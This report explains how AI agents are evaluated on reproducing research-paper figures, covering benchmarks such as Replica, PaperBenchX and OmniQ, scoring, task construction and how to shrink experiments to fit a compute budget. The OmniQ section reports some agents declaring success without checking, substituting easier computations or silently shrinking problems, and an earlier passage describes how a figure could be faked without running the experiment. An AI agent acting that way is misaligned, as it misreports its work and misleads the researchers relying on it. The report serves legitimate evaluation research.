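# Evaluating AI Agents on Reproducing Figures from Research Papers: Compute Budgets and Signs of Scientific Judgment

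## What an agent is asked to do when it reproduces a figure

Figure reproduction is a test for AI systems that do research work. An evaluator gives the system a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce one of the paper's results figures. The system has to work out from the text which experiment produced the figure, write and run the code, and plot the results, often in about an hour and on far less hardware than the original experiment used.

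These tasks attract interest because a paper rarely specifies every detail of the work it reports, so anyone repeating the work has to make research decisions. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on tasks of this kind gave a system named Faraday "a modicum of research taste". How much a score can show about taste, or about scientific judgment more generally, depends first on which decisions the task leaves to the agent.

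### Agents, rollouts and budgets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, issuing a command and reading the result each time, until it finishes or runs out of time. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory of earlier steps. Falck and colleagues use a deliberately simple harness with five tools, for running shell commands, editing files, reading files, listing directories and searching. The harness never shortens its record of the conversation, so the attempt ends when the agent reaches its token limit, even if the task is unfinished. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, with every step recorded.

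Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run code themselves. Faraday, a planner agent, decides what to investigate and hands the programming to Codex.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel, and most neural network training runs on GPUs. The compute budget is the limit on what an agent may use, whether the evaluator measures it in clock time, hardware, tokens or money. For Replica, the collection of tasks on which Faraday trained, the budget is 60 minutes and a one-seventh share of an H200, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. Some published experiments fit easily within that budget, but others are too large, so the agent has to devise a scale-down, a smaller version of the experiment that still tests the same claim.

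### Four activities, two words

Redrawing a chart from its image is the task most easily mistaken for figure reproduction. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,896 tasks built around it. In 1,016 of them, a model is given only a chart image and must write code that draws the chart. In another 1,016 it also receives the raw data, and in the remaining 864 it corrects a faulty chart over several turns of dialogue. A panel of model judges awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight criteria, including chart type, layout, axes and colour, for a maximum of 16. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest from the image alone, with 9.0, but dropped to 6.7 when also given the raw data. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 7.8 from the image alone and 7.4 with the data.

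Newer models have since replaced both, so their scores are dated, but the type of mistake they made is still informative. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance*, the stronger models tended to get the visual structure right but put data series on the wrong axes, an error in reading and plotting the figure. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes chart-to-code benchmarks as tests of whether a program recovers the visual encodings, the data and the plotting logic. These tests don't check how the numbers were produced, and a model could earn all 16 points without running an experiment.

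Rerunning the authors' code involves an experiment that somebody else has already designed and programmed, so the agent mostly has to install software, find the right command and check that the numbers agree. Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility* quotes an early proposal for reproducing figures by rerunning code. In 1992, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his co-author Martin Karrenbach described a button in every figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs.

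An agent that has only the paper must rebuild the experiment, which is much harder than rerunning existing code. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) tested tasks between these two extremes by deleting functions from the original code and asking agents to fill the gaps and run the result. The best pass rate was 36.5% with one function missing and 9.6% with two. Those agents ran on models that are now old, so the size of the drop is more informative than either pass rate.

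Repeating a study on new data tests its claim against new evidence. For example, one of Replica's figures concerns the claim that training neural networks with Adam, a widely used method, becomes unstable at some settings if a particular correction step is left out. The original experiment used images of handwritten digits, and Falck and colleagues also made a variant that tests the same claim on images of clothing. A successful result on the clothing images helps show whether the claim holds beyond digits, which rebuilding the original figure cannot do.

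Researchers disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found different groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other". According to Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?*, the economist Michael Clemens counted more than 70 terms for replication and related ideas in social science alone. The works above also use the two words differently. For Kim and colleagues, reproduction means running existing code and replication means writing it afresh. In the course notes *7.1 Reproducibility & Replicability*, reproduction uses a study's own data and replication uses new data. Zhang and colleagues call it replication when the model has only the image and reproduction when it has the data too. The task prompt in Replica uses both words, telling the agent to "replicate the missing plot by reproducing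 the experiments".

In this report, figure reproduction means rebuilding and running the experiment behind a paper's figure to obtain the figure again. Several groups that study this call it replication.

### What a results figure contains

A results figure has a claim, an experiment that tests it, and a measured quantity on each axis. One figure in Replica comes from the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton on recognising images with deep neural networks. The claim is that a small network learns about six times faster with one type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, than with the older tanh type. The experiment is to train the same network twice on the same images, changing only the neurons. The axes show training error and the amount of training, and "faster" means reaching 25% error sooner.

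A reproduced figure can look different from the original and still succeed. If the ReLU network were five times faster on a plot with different colours and a different range, most readers would accept that the claim had held up. Two curves drawn by hand would not support the claim, even if their shapes were exactly right. The instructions in Replica therefore rank the scientific claim and the overall trend above an exact match on individual data points.

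### A worked example

In *Additive Logistic Regression*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) try to explain why boosting, which builds a classifier in rounds, works so well. Each round fits a very simple rule to the training data, with more weight on the cases that are still uncertain or wrong, and the final prediction adds up all the rules. They argue that this sum amounts to a familiar statistical model in which separate terms add up to the log-odds of a class, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. If every rule uses a single input, each input has its own term. Their Figure 5 shows these terms for artificial data whose true structure is known.

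An agent with this task in Replica receives the paper without Figure 5, together with the caption. It has to simulate the data first. Each of 2,000 training points consists of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the class of a point depends on its squared distance from the origin:

r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²

Points with a small r² form the inner class, and the rest form the outer class. Friedman and colleagues set the threshold so that the classes are about equal in size. That puts it at the median of r², which is roughly 9.34 for ten standard normal inputs.

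Next comes the fitting. The simple rule is a stump, a decision tree with a single split: it returns one constant if a chosen input xⱼ lies at or below some cut-off t, and another constant if xⱼ lies above it. The boosting method is LogitBoost, which keeps a current estimate p of each point's probability of belonging to, say, the inner class. With y equal to 1 for inner points and 0 for outer ones, every round computes

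z = (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), with weight w = p(1 − p)

and finds the stump that best predicts z by weighted least squares. The value of z is large where the model is confidently wrong. The new stump goes into the running total F, and the new total gives new values of p for the next round.

Because each stump looks at only one input, the agent can afterwards sort the stumps by input and add up each group:

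F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₀(x₁₀)

The figure consists of these ten functions, each plotted against its own input. The true boundary between the classes depends only on the sum of the ten squared inputs, so the curves should be close to parabolas and resemble one another. They are U-shaped for the outer class. Friedman and colleagues plot the inner class, for which the U is upside down because a large value of any input makes a point less likely to be in the ball. The scoring guide for this task accepts either direction.

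| Step | What the paper fixes | What the agent must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ten standard normal inputs, 2,000 training points | The random seed; one simulated data set or several |
| Classes | A threshold on r² that makes the classes about equal | The theoretical median or the sample's own; which class to code as 1 |
| Fitting | LogitBoost with stumps | The number of rounds; own code or a library |
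| Curves | The sum of all stumps that split on the same input | Where to centre each curve; how to scale the log-odds |
| Plot | Ten curves, one per input | The range and layout |

Most of the right-hand column is harmless. Some authors define F as the log-odds and others as half of it, so an agent that picks the other convention gets curves of the same shape at twice or half the height. Only about five of 2,000 standard normal draws lie further than 3 from zero, so the outer ends of every curve depend on a few points and will be noisy whatever the agent does.

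The number of rounds matters more, and neither the caption nor the discussion of Figure 5 gives it. After a few dozen rounds, each curve is a coarse staircase of two or three steps, and the parabola is hard to see. With more rounds, the curves become smoother and taller. Their height has no natural limit because the radius determines the class without any noise, so the true probabilities are 0 and 1, which have infinite log-odds. An agent could therefore do everything correctly and still not match the height of the published curves.

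The paper provides a way to check the fit. For the same simulated problem, Friedman and colleagues report an error rate of 0.054 with stumps after 800 rounds, averaged over repeated simulations with 10,000 fresh test points each. If an agent simulates its own test set and gets an error rate near 5%, its LogitBoost very probably works. Replica's rules allow agents to check their work against the rest of the paper in this way. But the check is optional, and an agent that plots its first fit without it still produces ten curves.

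The fixed steps leave the agent less room to choose. The paper also applies larger trees, with eight end points, to the same problem. An agent that used those would get a working classifier but could not reproduce the figure, because a larger tree mixes several inputs and its output no longer splits into ten separate curves.

A task is underspecified when its description leaves open choices that affect the result. In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, Plesser (2018) gives the ideal as a description detailed enough for other scientists with the skills and means to follow the steps. Falck and colleagues hold that no paper meets this ideal, since a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery". Friedman and colleagues come close, because their data are simulated, they print their algorithms, and the full-size computation runs well within the hour. Another figure in Replica,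 from a 2022 paper on a "generalist agent", is meant to show that a single pretrained model reaches a large fraction of expert performance across many control tasks. To reproduce it, the agent has to decide how small a model to train, which tasks to train it on, and what to use as an expert. A poor decision can produce a tidy plot that no longer tests the claim.

### Why evaluators use figures

When an agent reproduces a figure, the evaluator knows which result it should obtain and can compare its output with the published version, but the agent must still work out much of the method. Other tests of research ability tend to lack either a clear basis for comparison or this freedom in method. Benchmarks with an exact numerical score are easy to mark, but the agent knows precisely what to improve. Asking an agent for an entire new paper leaves almost everything open, and Falck and colleagues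 point out that the judges then have to imitate peer review, with little ground truth and considerable noise.

Falck and colleagues call the task "inherently non-verifiable", meaning that no automatic test can settle whether an attempt succeeded. In the boosting example, an agent could plot the function −x² ten times, add a little noise, and get something close to the original without fitting any stumps. It would not have to guess the shape, because the text describes the curves as approximately quadratic. So whoever grades the attempt has to read the code as well as look at the plot.

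## How the benchmarks are built and how often agents succeed

Benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce published results differ mainly in how much of the original study they supply. According to Falck and colleagues, giving an agent more material makes its answer easier to mark but makes its score a weaker measure of whether it can replicate research. At one extreme, the agent only has to rate a finished reproduction. Other benchmarks supply the study's original code, the code with parts removed, or just the paper.

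### Benchmarks that supply code

CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent is given each paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the output, such as what accuracy a model reached. At the hardest level, it must first work out which software to install and which command to run. The best agent in the original tests used GPT-4o and solved 21% of the tasks at that level.

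Agents have since come close to the maximum. In December 2025, Kapoor reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the harness built for the benchmark and 78% in Claude Code. He then checked the failures by hand, found correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected, and raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The model was the same throughout, so a difference between scores on two benchmarks can easily come from the harness or the marking rather than the model's ability.

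Kim, Wilf and colleagues used the AutoExperiment benchmark (2025) to test agents on code with missing functions. The agent receives the paper, the remaining code and the command that runs the experiment. The remaining code fixes the data, settings and output format, so the agent has far fewer decisions to make than if it had only the paper. Even so, the success rate fell from 36.5% with one missing function to 9.6% with two. If the two gaps were independent and each as hard as a single one, an agent would fill both about 13% of the time (0.365²). The measured rate is a little lower, although the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

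### Benchmarks that supply only the paper

In PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, the agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write all the code for the paper's experiments. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 requirements, and a model grades each one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the available credit on average. Machine-learning PhDs who attempted a small subset of the papers earned 41.4% after 48 hours.

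CORE-Bench's first result was also 21%, but that was the share of tasks the agent solved. PaperBench's 21% was partial credit, which an agent could earn without completing a single paper. Both results are several model generations old, so they are better evidence of how early agents performed than of what agents can do now.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to astrophysics in ReplicationBench. Much of that field relies on public archives of observations, so an agent can repeat an analysis without collecting new data. The papers' authors helped split each paper into tasks, each aimed at a key result. Even the best models scored under 20%. PRBench, by Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers from start to finish. Falck and colleagues group it with PaperBench because in both, the agent has the paper but not the code, and a judge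 grades the attempt.

### PaperBenchX and the cost of a strict pass mark

Machine-learning experiments mostly run on similar software, which makes them convenient for testing agents but unrepresentative of science. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, built 93 tasks from 93 papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics (devices that guide or filter light), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent has to use each area's specialist programs. A simulation in these programs can finish without an error and still model the wrong physical system.

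An expert chose a claim from each paper and reproduced it first to make sure the task was possible within its limits. The expert then reran this reference solution from a clean start and tested the marking scheme on successful, partly successful and invalid attempts, after which two other experts reviewed the task. This took more than 1,000 hours in total, or about ten hours per task. The agent receives the paper, a written specification of what to reproduce, and the software, but not the reference solution or the marking scheme. Its time limit is between 4 and 72 hours, with a median of 7.

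Agents submit a package of code. The evaluators delete any results that come with it, restore the package in a fresh container with no internet access, and run it again. Only results that this rerun regenerates can earn credit.

One of the 12 tasks Wu and colleagues have made public concerns an optical grating, a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it. The agent must simulate it in Meep, a free program for electromagnetic fields, and recover the resonances the paper reports. Some criteria check that the simulated grating has the right six layers and that the slots go all the way through. Others check that the rerun produces real Meep logs and raw data. A third group tests the result, including whether incoming and outgoing power balance and whether the answer stays the same on a finer simulation grid.

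Each criterion i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The score for the task is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the task counts as fully reproduced only if R is above 0.9. The median task has 38 criteria. If they all had equal weight, an agent could fail three of them completely and still pass (35/38 is 92.1%), but a fourth failure would sink it (34/38 is 89.5%).

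Wu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, with an average score of 59.08%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Across all ten combinations, the average score was 49.26% and the average rate of full reproduction was 8.60%. For 71 of the tasks, no combination achieved full reproduction. The other 22 were each fully reproduced by at least one combination, 11 of them by only one or two.

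Agents lost the most credit in the final stage. On average, they earned 62.73% for setting up the scientific model and 61.83% for running it, but only 42.91% for analysing the output and showing that it supported the claim. In a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for running the simulations but 41.9% for validation. Even when agents scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, they fully reproduced the result only 17.4% of the time.

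### How Replica makes its tasks

Ten hours of expert work per task is feasible for a test of 93 tasks, but training an agent requires tasks that take much less expert work to build. Falck and colleagues therefore automated most of the construction of Replica. They selected 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026 and obtained 310 tasks, with 1 to 13 per paper and a median of 2. The 242 training tasks all come from machine-learning papers, while the 68 held-out tasks come from papers that apply AI to the sciences, for example to weather forecasting or the design of molecules.

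Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reads images as well as text, powers a process with three stages:

1. A scan of the paper finds every results plot in the main text, together with its caption.
2. The model draws a box around each plot. A checking step tests the box and sends it back for repair if it is wrong.
3. The process removes the figure from the PDF in a way that nobody can undo.

Each task consists of a caption, a gold plot and a copy of the paper without that figure. Falck and colleagues then inspected every task by hand and discarded those in which part of the figure was still visible, the figure was not a results plot, or the caption belonged to something else. The inspection seems to have missed some errors, because they fixed the captions of 17% of the tasks shortly before the end of Faraday's training.

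Falck and colleagues estimate that the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year. Inspecting the tasks by hand would be hard to sustain at that rate, and a larger collection would include more results that don't replicate. They think their choice of highly cited papers has mostly protected them from replication failures so far.

Along with its 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200, the agent gets an open internet connection and access keys for several commercial language models, which it needs for papers that study such models. The task prompt sets these limits:

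- The agent may not look up or download the original paper.
- It may not use existing code that is specifically related to the paper or derived from it, although general libraries and code from other papers that it cites are allowed.
- It must write the method itself if the method is the paper's main contribution.
- It may not work out the data points from other parts of the paper and plot those.
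- It loses credit if it shrinks an experiment that would have fitted within the budget at full size.

An agent with internet access could break these instructions, so the judge has to check the record of the attempt for violations. Removing the figure makes this easier, because an agent would have to download the original to copy it, and the download would appear among its commands.

### How coding agents fared on Replica

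Falck and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent attempted every task eight times. A rubric judge scored each attempt between 0 and 1, and the agent's score for the task was the average of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, but none came close to the maximum score. All three models have since had successors, so their ranking now matters less than which kinds of task they scored poorly on.

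On the training papers, every agent did worse the more recent the paper was. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less text about recent papers, and because recent experiments tend to need more computing power, which makes a good scaled-down version harder to find. Qwen3.6-27B, the model from which they trained Faraday, had the lowest scores before that training, and its scores also fell fastest with publication year.

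Papers on language processing and language models were the hardest for all the coding agents, and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. The held-out science papers were generally harder than the machine-learning papers, possibly because they require expertise in more than one field.

The pattern by topic adds little to the pattern by year, because classical statistics papers tend to be old and need little compute, while papers on large language models are recent and need a lot. Comparing recent papers that need little compute with older ones that need a lot would help separate the effects of age, compute and subject, but the published results do not include this breakdown.

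### Whether the models already know the papers

A benchmark is contaminated when its material appears in a model's training data. The papers in Replica are famous, and Falck and colleagues have no doubt that current models were trained on some of them, including their figures. They don't consider this a serious problem, for two reasons. First, nobody kept a record of the work that led to each figure, so no model can have learned from one. Second, the original researchers often had very different hardware and deadlines, so an agent that remembered what they did would still have to work out how to use its 60 minutes.

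The second argument is stronger, at least for experiments too large for the budget, because an agent that knows exactly how the original model was trained still has to decide what to cut. The argument applies less to small experiments, such as the boosting example, which an agent can run at full size.

The first argument is true of the day-to-day work behind a paper but leaves out its code. Many implementations of well-known methods are public, and a model may have seen them in training. The rules forbid an agent from fetching code derived from the paper, but they cannot stop it from writing similar code from memory. An agent that did this would still run a real experiment and produce a valid figure, but it would make fewer decisions itself. Older and more popular papers would also be easier to reproduce, which fits the trend by year.

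Changing the result that an agent has to reproduce can limit how much it gains from remembering the original paper. Falck and colleagues did this for figures from ten papers, including the one on Adam, by changing either the data or the claim. Wu and colleagues keep 81 of their 93 tasks private, which protects the specifications and marking schemes but not the papers. They leave the published values visible, but an agent that only repeats them earns nothing, because credit depends on the results when its code is rerun.

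### OmniQ and mistakes in the papers themselves

The benchmarks described so far treat a failed attempt as the agent's failure. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked how often the paper was at fault. Their benchmark, OmniQ, began with 60 studies, split roughly evenly among simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers, designing algorithms for quantum computers, and measuring the properties of quantum systems. They chose studies that had appeared in leading journals and conferences and that an agent could reproduce with realistic computing resources.

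Eight combinations of model and harness independently attempted one result from each study, with a computing budget similar to the original study's. Du and colleagues compared the attempts with one another and with any code the original researchers had released, and experts in the field verified the findings. They found problems in 18 of the 60 studies and sorted them into three levels.

**Level I** covers missing details that a reader can recover from the released code or with an expert's help. The example is a study of quantum error mitigation, which tries to correct for the noise in a quantum computer's output. The study trains a machine-learning model on short computations and tests whether its corrections still work on longer ones. The paper states that each split in the model's decision trees considers only one input feature, but in the code each split can consider all of them. Agents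 that followed the text lost the reported advantage on longer computations, and following the code restored it.

The code sets max_features to 1.0. In scikit-learn, a popular library for this kind of model, the whole number 1 means one feature, while the decimal 1.0 means all of them. Misreading this setting may explain the paper's mistake.

**Level II** covers local errors that experts can resolve from the code, the figures or the wider context. The example is a study that groups quantum states by their topological order, a type of large-scale structure, without giving the algorithm any correct groupings to learn from. The study measures the quality of the groups with the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 for poor separation to 1 for clear separation. At one setting, the paper reports about 0.59, but the reproduction gave 0.29. The experts found that reaching the published value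 took an extra two-step procedure that the paper doesn't mention. When they applied the written procedure to the authors' own data, they got 0.24.

In this case, the experts changed the task so that the agent had to reproduce the conclusion instead of matching the numbers. The conclusion was that one way of comparing quantum states becomes less reliable as noise-like operations accumulate, while another continues to perform better. An agent then succeeded.

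The examples do not fit their definitions very well. The Level I case is a contradiction between text and code, and the Level II case is a missing procedure. In practice, the levels seem to reflect how much work an expert had to do to make the task usable.

**Level III** covers contradictions that experts cannot resolve from the published material. The only case is a study of quantum kernels, which measure the similarity between two data points after a quantum circuit has encoded them. According to the paper, kernels from highly expressive circuits become almost constant as the number of qubits grows, which makes telling data points apart very resource-intensive. A supporting figure plots the variance of a kernel K, with a value of 0.49 at two qubits.

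That value is impossible. K always lies between 0 and 1, so K² is never larger than K. If m is the average of K, then

Var(K) = E[K²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m) ≤ 1/4

The last step holds because m(1 − m) is largest when m is one half. No kernel of this kind can have a variance above 0.25.

Du and colleagues traced the error to the released code. The kernel is K = exp(−γC), where C is a distance and γ a constant, but the code calculates the variance of C instead of K. C can exceed 1, so its variance can exceed 0.25. This explains only part of the discrepancy. When they reran the code, the published values for 12 qubits were still more than ten times larger than the variance of C. The experts could not find the settings that had produced the published values, so they dropped the study from the benchmark.

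Replica has had no comparable audit, but there is a hint that it contains similar problems. When Falck and colleagues let a model rewrite the instructions for Codex based on earlier attempts, the new version included advice on what to do if a constant differs between the target figure and the body of the paper, for example 10⁵ in one and 10⁶ in the other.

### Success rates on the corrected papers

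After correcting the 17 problems at Levels I and II, Du and colleagues had 59 tasks on which failures could be more clearly attributed to the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code reproduced about 93% of them. Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each reproduced about 85%, and several other models in Codex exceeded 70%. Luna, a smaller GPT-6 model, reproduced about 42%. More expensive attempts did not reliably succeed more often.

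Du and colleagues also tested the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in six harnesses from outside developers. Success rates ranged from 19% to 48%, compared with 49% in DeepSeek's own harness. Some agents declared success without comparing their result with the paper. Others replaced the required computation with a less demanding one, or made the problem smaller without reporting it. The developers had tuned these harnesses for other kinds of work, and Du and colleagues conclude that such tuning does not carry over to quantum research.

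### Why 14% and 93% can both be right

The best agent fully reproduced about 14% of the tasks on PaperBenchX and about 93% on OmniQ. The two sets of results appeared within weeks of each other, and newer models explain very little of the gap. Wu and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, but several other models were tested on both benchmarks, including the three in the table below.

| Model | PaperBenchX, average score | PaperBenchX, fully reproduced | OmniQ, reproduced |
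|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7.53% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9.68% | about 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.47% | 7.53% | about 68% |

On both benchmarks, Opus 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in Claude Code on PaperBenchX and in its developer's harness on OmniQ. Each model's scores on the two benchmarks differ by at least 60 percentage points, while Opus 5.5 scores about 8 points higher than Opus 5 on OmniQ.

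The pass mark is probably a large part of the explanation. Opus 5 earned more than half of the credit on PaperBenchX but cleared the 90% threshold on only 7 of the 93 tasks. Du and colleagues decide whether each reproduction agrees with the paper's method and outcome, and consult experts in doubtful cases. They describe their criterion as strict too, but in the topological study they relaxed the target from specific numbers to a conclusion. An agent that got 0.29 instead of 0.59 could pass that revised task, but would lose credit under any PaperBenchX criterion that set a narrow tolerance around the reported value. PaperBenchX agents can also lose credit for results they did obtain if their package fails to regenerate them.

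The corrections to the papers also matter, but they account for at most about 30 points of the 79-point gap. A success rate of 93% on 59 tasks means about 55 successes. If, without the corrections, the agent had failed all 18 problem studies, it would have reproduced between 38 and 42 of the original 60 (63% to 70%), depending on where its four failures fell. This is the worst case, since an agent might notice some of the problems and work around them.

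Experts also screened PaperBenchX, but the screening helped agents less than it did on OmniQ, where the experts' corrections became part of the task. The PaperBenchX experts produced reference solutions to show that each result was obtainable, but the agents never saw them. If an expert had to fill a gap in the paper, the agent may have had to fill it again.

It is harder to tell how much the time limits contributed. Du and colleagues allowed 24 hours per task when they compared their own agent with the DeepSeek harness, while the median limit on PaperBenchX was 7 hours. But GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 3.28 hours per task on PaperBenchX, so it can't have run out of time on most tasks.

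The field probably matters more. Simulating a small quantum system mostly requires linear algebra, which an agent can write in ordinary code, while many PaperBenchX tasks require commercial engineering software with its own conventions for geometry, boundaries and convergence. Within PaperBenchX, the average score across all ten combinations was 34.05% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces, but 84.32% for computational materials science. The second figure is partial credit averaged over weak and strong models, and it is already close to what Opus 5 achieved on OmniQ.

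## How to shrink an experiment without losing its claim

Many published experiments will not fit within Replica's one-hour limit, so the task tests planning as well as programming. A larger budget mostly changes which papers are difficult to fit. *RECLAIM* (2026), a similar benchmark, gives each attempt a fixed number of hours on H100 GPUs, which the agent still has to divide among its runs.

When an experiment is too large, Falck and colleagues tell agents to run "the most faithful scaled-down version you can". They suggest a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as a network's starting weights, so a new seed gives an independent repeat.

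Needless shrinking loses credit, so the agent needs to know how long the full experiment would take before it cuts anything. It can usually estimate this by timing a short stretch of training. If 200 steps take 10 seconds, the paper's 50,000 steps will take about 42 minutes, and a figure that needs only one such run fits within the hour.

### What the smaller version has to keep

A scaled-down experiment is faithful if it keeps the comparison and the property under test. The comparison is made up of the methods or conditions contrasted in the figure and the quantity used to compare them. The property is the feature of the experiment that the claim is about.

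One of Replica's figures comes from a 2002 paper by Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber on the LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences. They added "peephole" connections, which let the gates controlling the memory read its contents. The claim is that a network with peepholes learns to measure the time between spikes in a signal from less training data than one without, especially when the intervals are long. To shrink the experiment, an agent could use fewer seeds and test a few interval lengths instead of the full range. It would lose the comparison if it left out the network without peepholes. Testing only very short intervals would keep both curves, but the task might no longer require the precise timing that peepholes are meant to help with.

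The instructions for Codex that a model rewrote using earlier attempts include a similar rule. The agent should preserve the property that the figure tests and save time by reducing breadth, meaning fewer games, data points, examples or seeds. This is a sensible default, but some claims depend on breadth. Another figure in Replica tests the claim that dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, lowers the error at every network depth and width tried. An agent that tests a single network can show that dropout helped there, but not that it helps at the other depths and widths.

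### What each cut saves and what it risks

Removing seeds, datasets or sweep points (the settings at which the figure measures each method) saves time in direct proportion. Fewer seeds make it harder to tell a real difference from luck. With fewer datasets, the result may hold only for the ones that remain. Fewer sweep points show less of a trend; two can show that a curve rises, but not that it levels off or turns down. An agent that has to drop sweep points should usually keep ones that are far apart. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) expect a few well-separated model sizes to be much more informative than many similar ones.

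Shrinking the model saves more. If the amount of training data shrinks along with the model, the cost falls with the square of the size, so a half-size run costs a quarter as much. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives the example of five runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size. Their combined cost is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55

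or 55% of one full-size run.

But small models are harder to tune. Their performance depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. Lourie and colleagues trained language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and counted how many came close to the best result for their size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They also looked for a scaling law, a smooth relationship between model size and error. They could not see it at all with 4 configurations per size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

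An agent that shrinks a model and copies the paper's learning rate may therefore handicap one of the methods without noticing. This can happen in full-size research too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW, the usual baseline, up to twice as fast. Papers on several newer optimizers had claimed a speed-up of about that size over AdamW.

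Shortening training saves time proportionally, but it can change which method wins. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimizer Sophia could beat AdamW in runs of 8,000 steps but got much worse in longer ones. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon worked best with relatively little training data, but two others overtook it with at least eight times the standard amount. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends testing model size and training length separately, because a short run can mislead even if the small model is a good stand-in for the large one.

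To shorten a training run, it is safer for the agent to compress the whole learning-rate schedule than to stop a long run early. Most recipes gradually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, a phase that a run stopped early never reaches. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change during this phase.

### A worked budget

In a hypothetical example, a figure compares two methods at five model sizes, with five seeds for each combination. That makes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 runs of 40 minutes each, or about 33 hours in total. The agent has 60 minutes and can do only one run at a time. It needs 15 minutes for reading, programming and plotting, which leaves 45 for training.

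Suppose that one method is really 2 percentage points more accurate than the other at every size, and that results vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each method gets n seeds at a given size, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n)

With one seed per method, the standard error of the difference between the methods is 1.41 points, so the 2-point effect is only 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 2 points about one time in six. With three seeds per method, the standard error drops to 0.82 points, the effect is about 2.4 standard errors, and equally good methods would differ by that much only about one time in 70.

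| Plan | Runs | Minutes per run | Seeds | 2-point effect, in standard errors | If runs of 1.5 minutes halve the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at full length | 1 | 40 | 1, for one method | No comparison | No comparison |
| Two methods, five sizes | 30 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Two methods, three sizes | 12 | 3.75 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The single full-length run copies the original most closely, but it is the worst plan because it leaves no time to train the other method. Of the other two plans, the 30 short runs look better because they cover every size and use more seeds.

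But a run of 1.5 minutes is less than 4% of the original length, and the methods' results may have barely begun to differ by then. If the difference is only 1 point after 1.5 minutes but the full 2 points after 3.75, the 12 longer runs are the better choice.

The same trade-off applies to other budgets. Let T be the total training time, k the number of model sizes and t the length of each run. The agent can then afford n = T/(2kt) seeds. If d(t) is the size of the effect after a run of length t, the effect in standard errors is

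d(t) / √(2/n) = d(t) × √(T / (4kt))

Halving the run length t doubles the number of seeds, which multiplies the square root by about 1.41. Shorter runs are therefore worthwhile only if they preserve more than about 71% of the effect (1/1.41). Going from five sizes to three multiplies the square root by 1.29 and doesn't change the effect, but it removes two points from the curve.

This calculation treats each size separately. If the claim is only that one method is better on average, the agent can pool the sizes. The 30 short runs then provide 15 results per method, and a 2-point effect is 5.5 standard errors. If the short runs halve the effect, this falls to 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the 12 longer runs. The longer runs are still better, but either plan would now probably detect the difference.

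Start-up time also takes up a larger share of short runs. If loading the data and preparing the GPU takes 30 seconds per run, the 30-run plan loses 15 of its 45 minutes and the 12-run plan loses 6.

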